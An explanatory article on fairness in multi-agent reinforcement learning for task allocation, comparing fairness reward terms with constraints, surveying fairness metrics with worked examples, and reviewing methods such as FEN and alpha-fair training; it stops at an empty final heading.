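# Fairness in the reward function or as an explicit constraint in multi-agent task allocation

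## What is being decided when learning agents share out tasks?

Multi-agent task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team takes which task, and in what order. The members may be delivery drones, warehouse robots, taxis or software agents, and the tasks may be parcels, passengers, patients or cars queueing at a junction. When there are more tasks than the team can handle, the allocation determines both who does the work and who goes without service.

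If one computer knows every task and every agent beforehand, standard optimisation methods will find the best matching. Real fleets rarely have all this information in advance. *DISPATCH* (Liu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) studies a more realistic case, in which robots with different skills move around a space full of obstacles, tasks differ in workload and importance, and a task is unknown until a robot comes within sensing range. In such conditions, designers often have the agents learn to allocate tasks by practising in a simulator. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) lists traffic signals, warehouse robots, energy management and financial trading among the uses of such learning teams.

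A team of learning agents gets better at whatever its designer measures, which is usually a total, such as deliveries made or value delivered. A total doesn't show how deliveries are divided among task classes. A task class is a group of tasks that the designer treats as one kind when judging fairness, such as a district, a job type, or a triage level. Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues used three triage levels in *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026). A designer who wants every class to receive reasonable service can reward the agents for fair outcomes or impose a constraint that forbids unfair ones.

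### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a drone, its position, its battery level and the tasks waiting nearby) and picks an action, such as flying to a particular task. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training gradually changes the policy over many simulated days so that the agent receives more reward.

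The aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole run (an episode), usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. Because where and when tasks appear is partly random, training tries to raise the expected return, which is the average over many possible runs.

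A return is a sum, and very different distributions of service can produce the same sum. Training does not correct for this unless the designer builds in a correction. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) make the point in terms of regret, the gap between the best achievable performance and what an algorithm achieves. They write that it is easy to construct solutions with the lowest possible regret but unacceptable fairness.

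### Several agents, one team

With several agents, the next state and the reward depend on what all of them do. In the standard cooperative model, which Amato (2024) sets out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, all agents act at the same time, each on its own partial view, and the team receives one joint reward. Other designs give each agent its own reward but train the team on the sum, so the training target is still a total.

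Partial views make the problem very hard to solve exactly. An agent that sees little at a time does better if it remembers what it saw, so its policy has to cover every possible history of observations. By Amato's rough count, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and five steps has 2³², or about four billion, policies to choose from, and three such agents have 2⁹⁶ joint policies. In practice, designers use neural networks to approximate a good policy instead. Learning is also harder because the other agents change while each one learns, so the same action can have different consequences at different points in training.

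The most common remedy is to train the agents together and have them act separately. During training, in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the full state of the world and the other agents' policies. It may also use a central "critic", a network that estimates how well the whole team is doing, to help adjust each agent's policy. After training, the critic is no longer used, and each agent acts only on its own observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes this as the dominant arrangement and says it suits uses such as autonomous vehicles and multi-drone systems. Amato contrasts it with two alternatives. In one, a central controller also chooses the actions, which requires fast and reliable communication and scales badly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team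 size. In the other, each agent learns separately from the start.

How well each class is served depends on the whole fleet. During training, a central learner in a simulator can count the tasks of each class that the fleet has served. A drone in flight doesn't have that count unless the fleet shares it by radio. A designer can therefore use fleet-wide fairness figures while the agents train, but a rule that has to operate during real flights can use only what the agents know at the time.

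### Fair to the agents, or fair to the tasks

Workload fairness is about how evenly work or reward is spread across the agents. Wang and Xie give the example of a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stands idle for the whole episode. They still consider this allocation unfair because it wastes one robot's capacity and concentrates the work on the others.

Service fairness is about how evenly agents serve the different classes of task. Its basic measure is the service rate, the share of a class's tasks that the agents complete in time. In *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023) describe how a matching algorithm that maximises the number of rides in a taxi fleet may concentrate cars downtown, where requests are dense, and let service in the suburbs decline. People in the suburbs may then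 stop asking for rides, which gives the algorithm a reason to send even fewer cars there.

Kumar and colleagues are unusual in measuring both kinds of fairness in one system. They compared service rates across passengers grouped by pick-up and drop-off area, and income across drivers. The matching score included a separately weighted bonus for each side. In simulations with 1,000 vehicles and Manhattan taxi data, they tried 175 combinations of weights and bonus types. Fifteen beat the efficiency-only system on all five measures: two for passengers, two for drivers, and the overall service rate. So the two kinds of fairness can improve together, though in this experiment they did so only with small weights.

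Studies of learning teams mostly consider fairness to the agents. Wang and Xie describe an even distribution of the agents' rewards as the typical measure. However, readers can't tell from a good workload score which tasks were done.

### Why the best total leaves a class out

Take a fleet that can serve 60 tasks a day. Each day 60 tasks of class A arrive, worth 3 points each, and 40 tasks of class B, worth 1 point each. The reward is the value of the tasks completed. If the fleet serves b tasks of class B and spends the rest of its capacity on class A, the day's total is

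3(60 − b) + b = 180 − 2b.

The best choice is b = 0, where the fleet serves every A task and no B tasks and collects 180 points. Each B task it served would displace an A task and lower the total by 2 points.

| A tasks served | B tasks served | Service rate, A | Service rate, B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 180 |
| 50 | 10 | 83% | 25% | 160 |
| 36 | 24 | 60% | 60% | 132 |
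| 20 | 40 | 33% | 100% | 100 |

The best policy neglects class B because capacity is scarce and B tasks are worth less, however small the difference. If a B task were worth 2.9 points, the policy would still serve none, since each would take the place of a task worth 3. With capacity for 75 tasks, the fleet would serve 15 of class B, and with capacity for 100 it would serve everyone.

Carrying unserved tasks over to the next day does not help class B either. Sixty new A tasks arrive in the morning and fill the fleet again, while the backlog of B tasks grows by 40. This is called starvation, which means that a class waits indefinitely because others always come first.

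In real fleets, neglect can be partial, because a drone may pass a B task on its way to an A task and serve it with almost no extra effort, and a half-trained policy may serve some B tasks by accident. Neglect can still be severe. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulated 18 intersections in Colorado Springs at which robot vehicles decide when to enter the junction. Each approach road corresponds to a task class. They measured the longest unbroken stretch during which some approach had an average wait above 60 seconds. Under an earlier learned controller, whose reward had no fairness term, this stretch lasted 270 to 437 seconds of a 500-second window, depending on the share of robot vehicles in the traffic. Under conventional traffic lights, it lasted the full 500 seconds. The problem therefore arises without learning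 too, but in this case learning to maximise efficiency did not remove it.

Uneven workloads can also arise when agents are interchangeable and have time to spare. The total reward is then the same whichever of them does the work, so the reward favours neither an even split nor an uneven one, and the outcome depends a good deal on the training algorithm. In *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025), two standard algorithms (IQL and VDN) produced severe imbalance between agents when the reward had no fairness component, while another (MAPPO) produced balanced teams under the same conditions. In *AdaFair-MARL* (2025), Ekpo, Liur and colleagues used a further standard algorithm to train three agents with differing skills on a simulated resuscitation. Without a fairness term, the team succeeded 83% of the time, but one agent did practically all the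 work. The workload scored 0.33 on Jain's index, a measure of equality that runs from one third to 1 for three agents.

A better algorithm may happen to even out the workload, but it will not help class B in the running example. The optimum there is to serve nobody in class B, so an algorithm that gets closer to the optimum serves the class even less. The workload figures would not show this problem, because workload fairness is perfect if six drones each serve ten A tasks.

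### Three places to put fairness

A designer who finds the 180-point outcome unacceptable can change the reward, add a requirement the policy must meet on average, or restrict individual decisions.

A fairness term is a part of the reward function that adds reward for fair outcomes or subtracts it for unfair ones. The designer must specify a weight, which sets how much a given amount of unfairness lowers the reward. Islam and Li's controller starts with the reward for clearing a vehicle's own queue and subtracts 0.2 times the variance of the queue lengths on the eight approaches, so the agents lose reward when one queue grows far longer than the rest. The agents learn from a single number that combines the fairness term with the ordinary reward.

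An average constraint leaves the value of the tasks as it was and requires some long-run or expected quantity, such as a class's service rate, to stay above a threshold. The designer must specify the threshold. When it is a minimum service rate for a class, it is a floor. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which comes from research on safety:

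maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ.

Here π is the policy, V_r(π) its expected return, V_c(π) the expected total of a cost the designer wants to limit, and ξ the limit. In the running example, the cost could be the number of B tasks missed. A floor of 25% for class B would then mean missing at most 30 of the 40 B tasks a day. Because the limit applies to the expected number, a day with 35 missed tasks doesn't violate the constraint as long as the expected number is at most 30.

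A hard rule applies at every decision, and the policy cannot break it. The designer must specify the rule, for instance that no drone may start an A task while any B task has waited longer than two days. Wachi and colleagues' nearest equivalent is a constraint that must hold with probability 1 at every time step. Islam and Li's traffic controller handles fairness through a term in the reward but uses a hard rule to prevent collisions. If a vehicle chooses to enter the junction and the move would risk a collision, separate software overrides the choice.

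Authors do not use these labels consistently. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates cumulative constraints, which limit a sum or a mean, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at each step. Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations, including some that fall between these two types, such as a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Ekpo and colleagues describe their requirement that Jain's index of the agents' workloads stay above a threshold as a hard constraint. But they explain that enforcing it at every step would be intractable, so their training method uses a discounted average of the shortfall over the episode. It is therefore an average constraint, which a team can satisfy even if its workload is badly uneven for part of a run.

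## How is fairness between classes of tasks measured?

To use fairness as a reward term or a constraint, the designer has to choose which quantity to compare across classes, and then which formula combines the values into a single score. Most of the formulas come from economics and computer networking research, and they work as well for classes as for agents. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) applies its formulas to a list of payoffs that can belong to single agents or to groups.

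### What to compare

The simplest quantity is the service rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for communication networks, where each class of traffic has its own service agreement:

Qₖ = (tasks in class k that met their agreement) / (all tasks in class k).

The division matters because raw counts mostly reflect how many tasks were submitted in each class. But the denominator includes only tasks that reached the system, so a district that reports only half its needs can look well served.

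Waiting time is the natural alternative when the fleet eventually serves everyone. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how researchers share supercomputers, measures delay in three ways: waiting time, from submission to start; turnaround, from submission to completion; and slowdown, which is turnaround divided by the job's own running time. After an hour in the queue, a ten-minute job has a slowdown of 7 and a ten-hour job has a slowdown of 1.1. Because equal waits can produce very unequal slowdowns, the designer has to decide whether short jobs should wait less.

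A task's wait is complete only once an agent starts the task. In the running example, the fleet that served 60 A tasks and no B tasks has no completed B waits, so an average over completed waits would leave out class B. *ORCHID* (2026), a study of drones that provide network service to users on the ground, handles the same problem by counting every user without service as having a data rate of zero. It also reports coverage separately. The equivalent for waits is to include the time that unfinished tasks have spent in the queue so far.

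A schedule can have short waits and still miss many deadlines. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated 500 jobs, each with a deadline. First-in-first-out scheduling had an average wait of 557 minutes but finished only 341 jobs on time. A planner that knew every job in advance finished all 500 on time, with an average wait of 1,055 minutes. If late jobs can lead to deaths, the designer should compare schedules by missed deadlines or deaths, because choosing the shorter average wait here would have meant choosing the schedule that missed more deadlines.

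Comparing the value each class receives can also be misleading. If the fleet in the running example serves 60% of each class, class A receives 108 points and class B receives 24. Most people wouldn't call that unfair, since class A's tasks are worth more in total. Dividing the value received by the total value of each class's tasks (180 and 40 points) gives 60% for both.

### Measures of spread

Suppose there are n classes with service rates x₁ to xₙ and a mean rate x̄. Jain's index compares the square of the sum with the sum of the squares:

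J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n(x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

With service rates of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, the square of the sum is 2.50² = 6.25. Three times the sum of the squares is 3 × 2.165 = 6.495, so J = 6.25/6.495, or about 0.96. Someone who saw only this value would think the system nearly fair, though 40% of the tasks in the third class go unserved. If the fleet serves only a tenth of the tasks in every class, J = 0.09/0.09 = 1.

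Multiplying every class's service rate by the same factor leaves J unchanged, so the index doesn't measure how much service the classes get. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a rule that accepts or refuses tasks from four classes as they arrive. The rule scored 1.000 while serving about 44% of the tasks in each class. First-come-first-served scored 0.974 and served 37% of tasks in its worst-served class. The index is undefined when no class gets any service, because the formula gives 0/0.

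Jain's index is also less sensitive to one starved class when there are many classes. If k of the n classes get equal service and the rest get none, J = k/n, so starving one class lowers the score to 0.67 when there are three classes but only to 0.90 when there are ten. A designer could raise the score by splitting the well-served classes into smaller ones.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the rates divided by their mean, CV = σ/x̄. In the example it is 0.20. It contains the same information as Jain's index, since J = 1/(1 + CV²), so there is no point in reporting both. The Gini coefficient instead adds up the differences between all pairs of classes:

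G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Here it is 0.09, where 0 would mean perfect equality. Like Jain's index, CV and G cannot detect a fall in all the rates by the same proportion.

The largest gap, max x − min x, is the easiest measure to explain. In the example it is 0.35. It depends only on the best-served and worst-served classes, and it is small whenever all the rates are low. Rates of 0.10 and 0.05 differ by only 0.05, though one class is served at twice the rate of the other.

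Jain's index also depends on whether it is calculated from successes or failures. Suppose an ambulance fleet reaches 99% of one class of patients in time and 90% of another. The index is 0.998 for these success rates but 0.60 for the corresponding failure rates of 1% and 10%, not far above the minimum of 0.50 for two classes. Where a missed task may mean a death, people care about the tenfold difference in risk, which barely affects the index of successes. The largest gap between the classes is 9 percentage points either way.

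When Jain's index is computed on delays, a high value can simply mean that everyone waits equally long. Zachariadis and colleagues point this out and therefore always report the average delay beside the index.

### Measures that include the level of service

Kumar and Yeoh contrast measures of spread with social welfare functions, which combine equality and the amount of service in one score. The score stays the same if two classes swap service levels. It rises when service moves from a better-off class to a worse-off one, and when every class gets more. Measures of spread lack this last property. Going from 0.60 in every class to 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 makes no class worse off, yet Jain's index falls from 1 to 0.96. A team that maximised the index would level down, choosing the first outcome over the second even though it serves two classes worse and does not help the third.

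Max-min fairness maximises the lowest rate of any class, min x. This score falls whenever the worst-off class's rate falls, but it doesn't change with the other classes' rates as long as they stay above it. Rates of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 therefore score the same as 0.60 in every class.

The generalized Gini function softens this by giving every class some weight. It sorts the rates from lowest to highest and applies weights that never increase along the list:

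F = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ and weights that add up to 1.

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) halves the weight at each step, which for three classes gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The example then scores 0.75, the same as if all three classes had a rate of 0.75. The function is the ordinary mean when the weights are equal, and max-min when all the weight is on the lowest rate.

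Alpha-fairness reaches a similar compromise by making extra service count for less the more a class already has:

F = Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σᵢ log xᵢ when α = 1.

The raw score is hard to interpret, so Tu and colleagues convert it to the same units as the rates using ((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)). In the example, the rescaled score is 0.83 when α = 0 (the plain mean), 0.82 when α = 1 (the geometric mean) and 0.80 when α = 2. As α grows, it approaches the worst-class rate of 0.60. When α is 1 or more, a single class without service brings the rescaled score to zero however well the others do, so the score can't rank two policies that each leave a class without service.

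| Measure | Rates 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.60 in every class | 0.10 in every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Worst-class rate (max-min) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Largest gap | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Jain's index | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 1, rescaled | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Generalized Gini, halving weights | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

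The welfare scores rank the three cases sensibly, but they depend on a choice of α or of weights. The designer must decide how much total service to give up for the worst-off class, and no formula determines that choice. Combining the classes into one score also hides the differences between them. A generalized Gini score of 0.75 could mean that all three classes receive service at 0.75, or that one is at 0.60 and two are at 0.95.

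### Allowing for small differences

Designers rarely aim for exact equality, and may not care whether one class gets 82% and another 85%. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that ignores small differences, called the Minimum Reallocation of Excess. It was developed for fairness between agents, and is meant to measure how much would have to move from the over-served to the under-served to restore near-equality.

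The designer first sets a tolerance τ, such as 10% of the mean. Anyone inside that band around the mean has no excess. Anyone outside it has an excess equal to their distance from the band:

eᵢ = max(|xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄, 0).

If E is the total excess, the score is H = ½ Σᵢ |eᵢ − E/n|. Nguyen and colleagues also divide H by n to get an average per agent.

For example, if the fleet completes 95, 95 and 60 tasks from three classes of 100 each, the mean is 83.3 and a 10% band runs from 75 to 91.7. The excesses are 3.3, 3.3 and 15, their average is 7.2, and H = 7.8. The list of excesses is also useful on its own because it shows how far each class lies outside the band, in tasks. Nguyen and colleagues constructed four allocations with nearly the same scores on Jain's index, the Gini coefficient and similar measures. Their measure separated allocations with many mild violations from those where a few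 agents were far outside the band.

The score H is less convincing than the list. In this example, restoring near-equality would take a transfer of 15 tasks to the third class, not 7.8. The formula measures how unevenly the excess is distributed, and it counts both surpluses and shortfalls as excess. With two classes, both are equally far from the mean, so H is always zero, even if the fleet serves all of one class and none of the other. H is also zero with four classes at 100, 100, 0 and 0 tasks. Moving ten tasks from the second class to the third makes service more equal but raises H to 10, although Nguyen and colleagues state that such transfers never increase it.

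They suggest splitting the measure into parts above and below the mean when direction matters. For service fairness, the part worth keeping is probably the shortfall below the band, reported for each class.

Like the measures of spread, H can be low because little gets done. Nguyen and colleagues tested several training methods on four agents sharing one server. Agents acting at random scored 0.06, close to perfect, but used the server only 16% of the time. Agents that learned independently used it 99% of the time but scored 20.17, and the worst-off agent got almost nothing.

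### Which figures to report together

When there are only a few classes, the best report lists each class's service rate and the number of tasks that arrived in it, along with the overall share served. Readers can calculate every score above from these figures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise calls for reporting every class's rate together with the worst-class rate, and states that a method designed for fairness should improve the worst-class rate as well as the average.

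With dozens of classes, a list of the rate for each class is hard to read. A report should then give at least the worst-class rate, the overall share of tasks served and one measure of spread. Dehghan and colleagues report all three, using Jain's index for the spread. The worst-class rate is needed because the index can be high even when a class is neglected. The overall share shows whether the classes are equal only because all of them are served badly. Where tasks differ in value, the report should also include the total value, because a fleet can keep its completion count up by choosing easy, low-value tasks.

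### When some classes should come first

Equal service, the ideal so far, is wrong for triage, where urgent patients should wait less than others. If urgent, intermediate and minor cases wait an average of 5, 15 and 60 minutes, Jain's index of these waits is 0.55, while a policy that made everyone wait 30 minutes would score 1. Swapping the urgent and minor waits would leave the index at 0.55, because the formula does not depend on which wait belongs to which class. The same is true of the other scores in the table.

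A test for prioritised classes therefore needs two parts. The ordering part checks that more urgent classes wait less (W₁ < W₂ < W₃, where W₁ is the typical wait of the most urgent class). The starvation part checks that every class gets a minimum level of service, which could be a floor on the service rate or a cap on the longest wait, counting tasks still in the queue. A fleet that serves every urgent task but no minor ones passes the ordering part and fails the starvation part. If the cap is an hour, a fleet that makes every class wait 30 minutes fails only the ordering part.

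The ordering part doesn't specify how much shorter the wait for urgent tasks should be. One way to specify it is to give each class its own deadline, say 10 minutes, 30 minutes and 2 hours, and compare the share of each class's tasks that meet it. The service agreements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* work like this. Equal shares then make sense again as a target, because the deadlines already reflect the priorities. The cap on waiting is still necessary, because once a task has missed its deadline, leaving it for another week does not lower its class's share any further.

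### Long waits behind a short average

The ordering part has to use measured waits, because a rule that officially favours a class may not do so in practice. Chen, Anggraito and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Nonpreemptive Multiserver Job Scheduling with Quickswap*, found an example in data centres, where some jobs need one server, others need many at once, and the system can't interrupt a job once it starts. The rule there, the well-known Most Servers First, considers the largest jobs first. It is hand-written rather than learned, but the measurement problem is the same.

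When each job needs either one server or all of them, the rule runs large jobs until none remain, then small jobs until none remain. Small jobs keep arriving during their turn, so clearing them takes a long time when the system is busy, and large jobs pile up meanwhile. The next turn for large jobs is then longer, so small jobs pile up too.

Chen and colleagues simulated a workload with 26 job classes, based on records from Google's computing clusters. Under Most Servers First, the mean response time (from arrival to completion) stayed low at light to medium loads. Yet the heaviest jobs could take several orders of magnitude longer than the other classes. The average hid this because it weights each class by its share of jobs:

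E[T] = Σⱼ pⱼ E[Tⱼ],

where pⱼ is the share of jobs in class j and E[Tⱼ] is the mean response time of that class. In this workload, 0.34% of the jobs made up 85.8% of the computing load. Suppose those jobs took 100 minutes each and all others took 1 minute. The overall mean would be 1.34 minutes.

Chen and colleagues therefore also weight each class by its share of the load. In the same made-up case, that mean would be about 86 minutes. This weighting suits an operator whose income depends on server-hours, but it can hide poor results for the smaller jobs, which make up 99.66% of all jobs but carry only 14.2% of the weight. Only the separate means for each class avoid both problems.

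The proposed remedy, Quickswap, stops admitting small jobs once the number left falls below a threshold, so that large jobs get their turn sooner. On the Google-based workload, its variants brought the mean response times of the lightest and heaviest jobs close together and raised Jain's index across the classes. In a simpler test with 32 servers and two classes, both classes finished sooner on average than under Most Servers First, so the heavy jobs' long waits there were not needed to serve the light jobs well.

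### Unequal treatment inside a class

Even a complete list of class figures doesn't show how service is distributed within each class. If drones reach 60% of a district's addresses every day, the service rate is 0.60 whether the missed addresses change daily or stay the same. If they stay the same, 40% of addresses are never served (starvation), although the class looks moderately well served.

Tu and colleagues demonstrated the effect for agents, using taxi drivers. Their learned policy decides how many taxis should take each action, such as driving empty to another zone, but not which taxis. They simulated 10 to 60 taxis on a network of four zones in Midtown Manhattan and ran the same policy with two selection methods. One method picked taxis at random, and the other always chose those with the lowest identification numbers.

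Average driver rewards were similar whether the system picked taxis at random or always let the low-numbered ones go first, but the generalized Gini score was clearly lower in the second case. Under random selection, the score stayed close to the average reward, at 70.6 compared with 72.2 for ten taxis and a separate price for each route. The aggregate plan was identical in both cases, so all of the extra inequality came from how the system picked individual taxis.

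Random selection is enough only when individuals are interchangeable. Tu and colleagues prove that for identical drivers, any policy has a counterpart with the same average that gives every driver the same expected reward. Addresses are not interchangeable, since some are farther away or harder to reach, so the designer has to check directly for repeated neglect, for instance by splitting the district into smaller classes or recording how often the fleet misses each address. Liu and colleagues use no classes and compute Jain's index over the outcomes of individual tasks. This detects differences between tasks, but without a record of which address each task came from, it would miss an address that is repeatedly neglected.

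The measurement period also affects the result. Suppose a fleet serves only class A on odd days and only class B on even days. Jain's index is 0.50 each day, and so is its daily average, but computed over a fortnight the index is 1 because both classes have the same service rate. *ORCHID* averages the index computed at each moment, which would penalise such turn-taking.

Random runs create the same ambiguity. A policy that tosses a coin at the start of each run and then serves only one class gives both classes the same expected service rate, even though every run leaves one of them unserved. Scoring each run and then averaging gives a fairness score of 0.50, while averaging the service rates first gives 1. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) mentions earlier work that scored first and averaged afterwards to secure fairness within time steps as well as across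 them. The fortnight's figure is reasonable for parcels that can wait a day, but the daily score should be used for emergency patients, because serving the classes on alternate days would be a disaster for them.

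## How is fairness written into a reward function?

The simplest way to favour a neglected class is to multiply the value of its tasks by a weight:

r = Σₖ wₖ × (value of the class-k tasks completed in this step).

Training works as before, because only the reward for each task has changed. In the running example, though, a weight that leaves a B task worth less than 3 points doesn't change which tasks the fleet serves, and one that raises it above 3 makes the fleet serve all 40 B tasks and only 20 A tasks. Fixed weights don't adjust to how well each class is already being served. To get an outcome in between, the designer can make the reward depend on how evenly the fleet serves the classes.

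### Penalties on the gap between classes

One option is to subtract the difference in service rates from the day's total value V:

R = V − λ|x_A − x_B|.

The weight λ converts unfairness into points. If the fleet serves b tasks of class B, the service rates are (60 − b)/60 for class A and b/40 for class B, and the gap between them is 1 − b/24 until it closes at b = 24. Up to that point, each B task served lowers the total value by 2 points and the penalty by λ/24 points. The best policy therefore switches from serving no B tasks to serving 24 when λ rises above 48.

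Squaring the gap makes the allocation change gradually with λ, because an extra B task then reduces the penalty more when the gap is wide than when it is narrow. Once λ exceeds 24, the best number of B tasks is 24(1 − 24/λ). With λ = 48, the fleet serves 12 B tasks, for service rates of 80% in class A and 30% in class B. With λ = 96, it serves 18, for rates of 70% and 45%. Islam and Li's penalty on the variance of queue lengths is also a squared penalty.

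### Welfare functions in place of the sum

A designer can also replace the sum of values in the reward with one of the welfare functions from the last section. Suppose the fleet maximises log x_A + log x_B. Serving one more task in a class where n have been served raises the logarithm by roughly 1/n, whatever the size of the class, so the best plan is to serve 30 tasks from each. That gives class A a rate of 50% and class B a rate of 75%. Multiplying each logarithm by the number of tasks in its class brings both rates to 60%, so the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each class.

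Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method around such a function, for fairness between agents. The team maximises

J = E[Σᵢ U_α(ν + Vᵢ)],

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return from a given starting state, U_α is the alpha-fair function, ν is a positive constant that keeps its argument above zero, and E averages over starting states. Many learning algorithms adjust a policy according to the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. Here the advantage is a weighted sum over agents:

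A_F = Σⱼ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α.

If one agent expects a return of 10 and another a return of 2, and ν is negligible, a gain for the second counts five times as much as an equal gain for the first at α = 1, and 25 times as much at α = 2. The weights shift during training as these expected returns change.

The agents update their policies one after another in random order. Each agent limits how much it changes its policy and accounts for the updates that others have just made. Xu and colleagues prove that J never falls from one round to the next, and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could raise J by changing its own policy alone. Several agents changing their policies together might still raise J. The proof assumes positive, bounded rewards and exact calculation, but the practical versions estimate the advantages with neural networks.

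The method was tested on two games about shared resources. In Common Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. The fair versions spread the apples more evenly than versions trained on the total, and collected slightly more. In CleanUp, where someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, the gain in apples was minimal, and an earlier fairness algorithm without the guarantee seemed to do better. Training became unstable when α was above 1, because the weights of well-off agents nearly vanish. Learning then depends on the worst performers, and the updates become erratic if those agents get stuck.

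The same weighting could serve task classes if the learner kept a separate value estimate for each class, but these experiments covered only agents.

### A reward that each agent can act on

A team-wide fairness score gives an individual agent little guidance, because when the score falls, the agent can't easily tell whether its own action or another agent's was responsible. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) proposed an early remedy, the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), which addresses how evenly agents share a scarce resource. Later studies still use FEN as a benchmark.

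Jiang and Lu measure an agent's utility uᵢ as its average reward per step so far, and unfairness as the coefficient of variation of these utilities. No agent can minimise that coefficient alone, because it depends on what all of them do. But when a resource is scarce, self-interested agents will keep it almost fully used, so the mean utility ū hardly moves whatever one agent does. If the agent treats ū as given, its own contribution to the variation is about (uᵢ − ū)²/ū², which it can control. This leads to the reward

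r̂ᵢ = (ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

The numerator rises as the team uses more of the resource, and c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step. The denominator grows as the agent gets further above or below the average, and the small constant ε (0.1 in the experiments) prevents division by zero.

Suppose four agents share one machine that is always in use, so ū = 0.25 and c = 1. An agent that holds the machine a quarter of the time receives 2.5 per step. An agent that holds it half the time, or never, receives 0.23. An agent that holds it too often can therefore increase its reward by letting the others use it. Jiang and Lu prove that if every agent finds its best policy for this reward over unlimited time, the team uses the whole resource and divides it equally.

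A single policy has trouble learning to maximize r̂ᵢ because an agent next to a free machine should take it when below the average and leave it when above, and the average shifts as the others learn. FEN therefore gives each agent a controller and four sub-policies. The controller picks the next sub-policy every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy learns from the ordinary reward alone. The other three are rewarded for behaving in ways the controller can tell apart and for varying their actions. Only the controller learns from r̂ᵢ. After training, it tended to choose the first sub-policy when the agent was below average and one of the other three when it was above. In one test, these three had learned to wait in different corners, away from the resource.

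The first experiment put four agents and one resource on a five-by-five grid:

| Training method | Time resource was in use | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent for itself | 96% | 1.57 | 0% |
| Maximise the worst-off agent's return | 47% | 0.30 | 7% |
| FEN's reward, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 10% |
| FEN's reward, controller and sub-policies | 90% | 0.17 | 18% |

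The reward alone accounts for most of the gain in fairness, and the controller mainly restores efficiency. Adding the controller to the worst-off method also raised resource use from 47% to 62%.

In a second experiment, ten agents grew larger and faster with everything they ate, so early luck gave an agent a growing advantage. FEN agents ate 830 items in total, against 791 for self-interested agents, and their coefficient of variation was 0.06 against 0.86. Fairness raised the total here because it kept all ten agents fast enough to contribute. The results were about the same when agents estimated ū by "gossip", in which each agent repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours. A fleet can therefore track such an average using only short-range communication.

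FEN's decomposition doesn't apply directly to task classes, because a class has no policy of its own and one drone may serve several classes in a day. The designer would have to work out how much each drone's choices changed each class's service rate.

Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did without the controller. In their study at MIT, each vehicle in a team had to reach a different goal, and fairness meant that the vehicles travelled similar distances. All of them received the same fairness reward:

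R_fair = λ tanh(μ/(σ + ε) − τ₀),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances so far. The tanh function levels off, so fairness far beyond the threshold τ₀ earns little extra. During training, a central program also assigned each vehicle a goal at every step so as to keep the longest trip short, and the vehicle lost reward in proportion to its distance from that goal. The vehicles had no such assignments after training.

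Aloor and colleagues trained the model with three vehicles and tested it with up to ten. Compared with a model trained on the assignments with the shortest total distance, its fairness score (μ/σ) was about 21% higher and its vehicles travelled about 7% farther. The two models differed in both assignments and reward. In one example run, the score rose from 3.45 to 4.81 with fair assignments alone and to 6.14 when the fairness reward was added, which suggests that both matter, though a single run is weak evidence.

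### Penalties on past and expected gaps

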